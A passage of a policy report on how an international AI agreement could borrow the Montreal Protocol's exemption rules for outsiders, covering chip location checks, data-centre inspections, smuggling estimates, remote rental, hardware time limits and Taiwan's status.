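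A chip can also help prove its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 400 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China. Its owner can delay the answer but cannot speed up the signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the weak point as the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer. Someone who extracted the key could have another machine in Malaysia answer in the chip's place.

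Companies are starting to check chip locations. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips must use its Fleet Intelligence technology to prove where the chips are (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). Nvidia set this condition for its own customers, so it does not cover other companies' chips, and governments cannot rely on it as they could on an independent inspector.

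The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be inspections, company attestations or location signals. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is one of several that members of Congress want to include in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for them (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

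### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Companies' experience so far shows what these checks can find and how they can fail.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked its sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An inspector who knows how many chips should be there can therefore find a large shortfall, but cannot tell from the inspection where the missing chips went. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the other 50,000 reached China.

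In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. To detect dummy equipment, inspectors would need to switch machines on and read the serial numbers from the chips. They would also need to arrive with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises a version of that bill for allowing "periodic" audits, since a company that knows the date can move equipment beforehand.

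Counting chips does not show how they are being used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding external devices, such as network taps and power sensors, to existing chips. Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden data centres and undeclared collections of chips.

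The reviewer would therefore need engineers with a right of access. A committee of ten governments that meets a few times a year could not do that work, but it could still decide disputed cases using the engineers' reports.

### How many chips go missing

At the December hearing, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

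Three research groups have tried to measure the trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published an estimate for 2024. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Asian trade records for individual shipments. Epoch AI combined criminal cases with evidence from the Chinese black market, and its *Geopolitics of AI* also compared Malaysian and Chinese customs figures.

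| Source | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| Epoch AI, known allegations | through 2025 | almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, estimated total | through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, customs figures | 2024–25 | China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, which recorded $0.6 billion of exports |

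Epoch AI gives a range for its total mostly because it doesn't know how much smuggling escapes detection. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, but roughly a third of China's. C4ADS's figure is much smaller because it counts only shipments whose documents name a restricted chip, and C4ADS says this figure almost certainly understates the total.

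### Why customs data was enough for CFCs

Customs codes caused trouble even for CFCs, and they are worse for AI chips because, according to the trade site World Trade Atlas, the standard product codes cannot separate them from ordinary chips and personal computers. Still, comparing Malaysian and Chinese figures is a check that the Ozone Secretariat could not easily have made on Hong Kong in 1993. A gap of more than $3 billion between the two would have justified an inspection, although some of it could have an innocent cause, such as two customs offices recording the origin of goods differently.

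The larger difference is that a small reporting error matters more for chips. If a country underreports 1,700 ODP tonnes of CFCs by 1%, the ozone layer is exposed to 17 extra tonnes. If a country with 100,000 H100s hides 1% of them, those 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Customs data was good enough for the Protocol partly because the harm rose in proportion to the amount of gas. An AI agreement meant to prevent even a single forbidden training run would need much more accurate data. One meant only to slow a country's overall progress could tolerate a larger error.

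### Resale and remote use

If an AI agreement copied Article 4(8)'s ban on trade with other outsiders, a country such as Malaysia, once certified, could not re-export chips to uncertified states. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). Such rules would be weak evidence that chips were not leaving the country.

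One solution would be to adapt the Protocol's Article 3 rule on exports to non-parties and forbid a certified state to subtract missing chips from its holdings, though no proposal described here includes this. If the state imported 136,000 chips and inspectors found 86,000, the other 50,000 would still count against its limit and reduce what it could buy next, which would give the government a reason to look for them. The rule would be harsh on a state whose customs service had been deceived, so the reviewer might restore the allowance once the state had prosecuted the smugglers or recovered the chips.

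The ban would also have to cover renting access to chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The chips never move, so location checks would not detect this use. CFC-12 could not be used remotely, and the ozone clause has no provision for remote use.

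### Making an expired exemption matter

The Parties could limit an ozone exemption to one year and expect importers to notice when it expired. To have the same effect with chips, an agreement would have to apply to chips the state already owns. It might do so in three ways.

The first is to build a time limit into the chip. Ansari describes a design in which small circuits hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. If the allowance lasted 90 days, ending a country's exemption would stop its chips within 90 days, much as a supply of CFCs runs out. But Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that chips with the feature would take another four years to become widespread. If work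 began in 2026, they would become widespread between 2031 and 2034. Chips sold without the feature would be unaffected unless engineers could retrofit them, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers retrofits especially valuable. Buyers might also refuse chips that a foreign body could turn off, particularly if hospitals or armed forces depended on them.

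Inspectors could instead make sure that the chips stay off. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to power down any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify, with continual checks by inspectors or other approved means. This needs no new hardware, but it does need cooperation from a state that has just lost its exemption, perhaps for refusing inspectors. A state could promise in advance to export or destroy its chips if its exemption ended, but the members would still have to enforce that promise.

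The third way is to offer less hardware and more rented computing power. Rental is an ongoing supply that a provider in a member state can end within minutes. An agreement could let a newly certified outsider rent first and buy chips only after several years of clean inspections. This seems the most practical of the three with existing technology, though it would disappoint governments that want data centres on their own territory.

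### States that want to join and states that do not

Almost every state that the Parties exempted by name was already on its way to ratifying. This suggests that an AI agreement should include a short exemption, with little paperwork, for states that are joining, because parliaments will again be slow to ratify. The exemption would need a safeguard that the Protocol did not, because a government could use two years of access to fill its data centres and then never ratify. Members could prevent this by releasing chips in instalments, with the largest after ratification.

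The pattern may not repeat, mainly because the most important outsider may be a rival power that stays out by choice. By the mid-1990s no significant producer or consumer of CFCs was left outside the Protocol. China has acquired about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Epoch AI, including chips it makes itself. With two million H100-equivalents, and the same assumptions as before, it could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about twenty minutes. China would still gain a lot from lawful access to more chips, since the Council on Foreign Relations projects that the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. But a government that regards AI as a matter of national survival might accept slower progress rather than admit foreign inspectors.

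The country outside the agreement could also be the United States. Other countries could hardly threaten to cut it off from the chip trade, because it has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and its companies design most of the chips.

A grace period before ratification would not help a rival of this kind. It would need a lasting exemption that did not require a promise to join, with inspections for as long as it held the chips. Members might reasonably object that such an exemption would remove the main reason for outsiders to join. Like the Protocol, which has a fund, an AI agreement would need to offer members benefits besides trade, such as a vote on the limits or help with building safe data centres. India's nuclear waiver is a warning that an outsider with enough power to get lasting access may also be able to negotiate a lower standard.

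### Decisions by class

When many states faced the HCFC ban at once, the annual Meeting of the Parties exempted them by category. The supply of new AI computing power doubles every nine months, so a country that had to wait a year for a decision would fall much further behind than an importer of refrigerant would. That is a reason to have a technical body apply a published list of conditions throughout the year, with a deadline for each decision and written reasons for any refusal. The members' assembly could set the conditions and keep the power to overrule the body.

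Class rules may suit chips badly, however, because mistakes are harder to undo. If a state wrongly certified its own compliance under the 2003 HCFC scheme, other Parties could stop selling it HCFCs the next year. Stopping chip sales would not stop a data centre from running on the chips it already had. Governments that export chips also have secret information about buyers and are unlikely to let a technical body require them to sell.

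A compromise would be to make the procedure stricter for larger quantities. A state that wanted to hold up to 1,000 H100-equivalents, for example, might qualify by meeting published conditions, while one that wanted 100,000 would need inspections and an individual decision. The limit would have to apply to the state's whole stock, because otherwise a state could reach 100,000 through a hundred small orders. The published conditions would also need to include the ban on resale, which the Parties left out for HCFCs in 2003 and 2012.

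### Taiwan as the main supplier

The word "State" kept Taiwan from applying under Article 4(8), and the Parties could accept this because Taiwan was a minor part of the CFC market. But Taiwan is the main source of AI chips. Epoch AI tracks the leading AI chips by the advanced silicon wafers and packaging they use, and TSMC makes both. TSMC has some factories abroad, so its share of production is a little larger than Taiwan's. Taiwan's status also affects how it appears in trade statistics. In the data that World Trade Atlas uses, the largest chip exporter of 2024, with 23.9% of the total, is listed as "Other Asia, nes", the label that covers Taiwan.

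An agreement that copied Article 4 would have no good way to treat Taiwan. If the members treated it as an outsider, they would have to stop buying most of the chips they use, and only states could receive the exemption that could lift the ban. If they decided, as the United States did for CFCs, that the ban did not apply because Taiwan is not a state, Taiwan would be free to supply chips to everyone else outside the agreement.

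Drafters could avoid both by opening the exemption to any state or customs territory whose authorities meet the conditions. European law did nearly this for ozone in 2000, and the WTO has admitted Taiwan as a customs territory. The agreement would also need conditions for producers, because the ozone clause's conditions mainly concern whether an outsider can be trusted to buy, and Taiwan would have to show whom it sells to.

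Allowing Taiwan's authorities to apply under the clause may fail, mainly because China is likely to object. China matters at least as much to an AI agreement as it did to the Protocol. China and Taiwan are both members of the WTO, but China might refuse to let Taiwan's authorities apply to a body that deals with national security.

If so, the members could attach the conditions to factories, agreeing to buy advanced chips only from those that admit inspectors and report every sale, wherever they are. TSMC could accept those terms by contract without anyone having to settle Taiwan's legal status. But the contract would not bind other companies in Taiwan, including those that build servers, so the members would still depend on Taiwan's government to stop chips from being exported to the wrong destinations.
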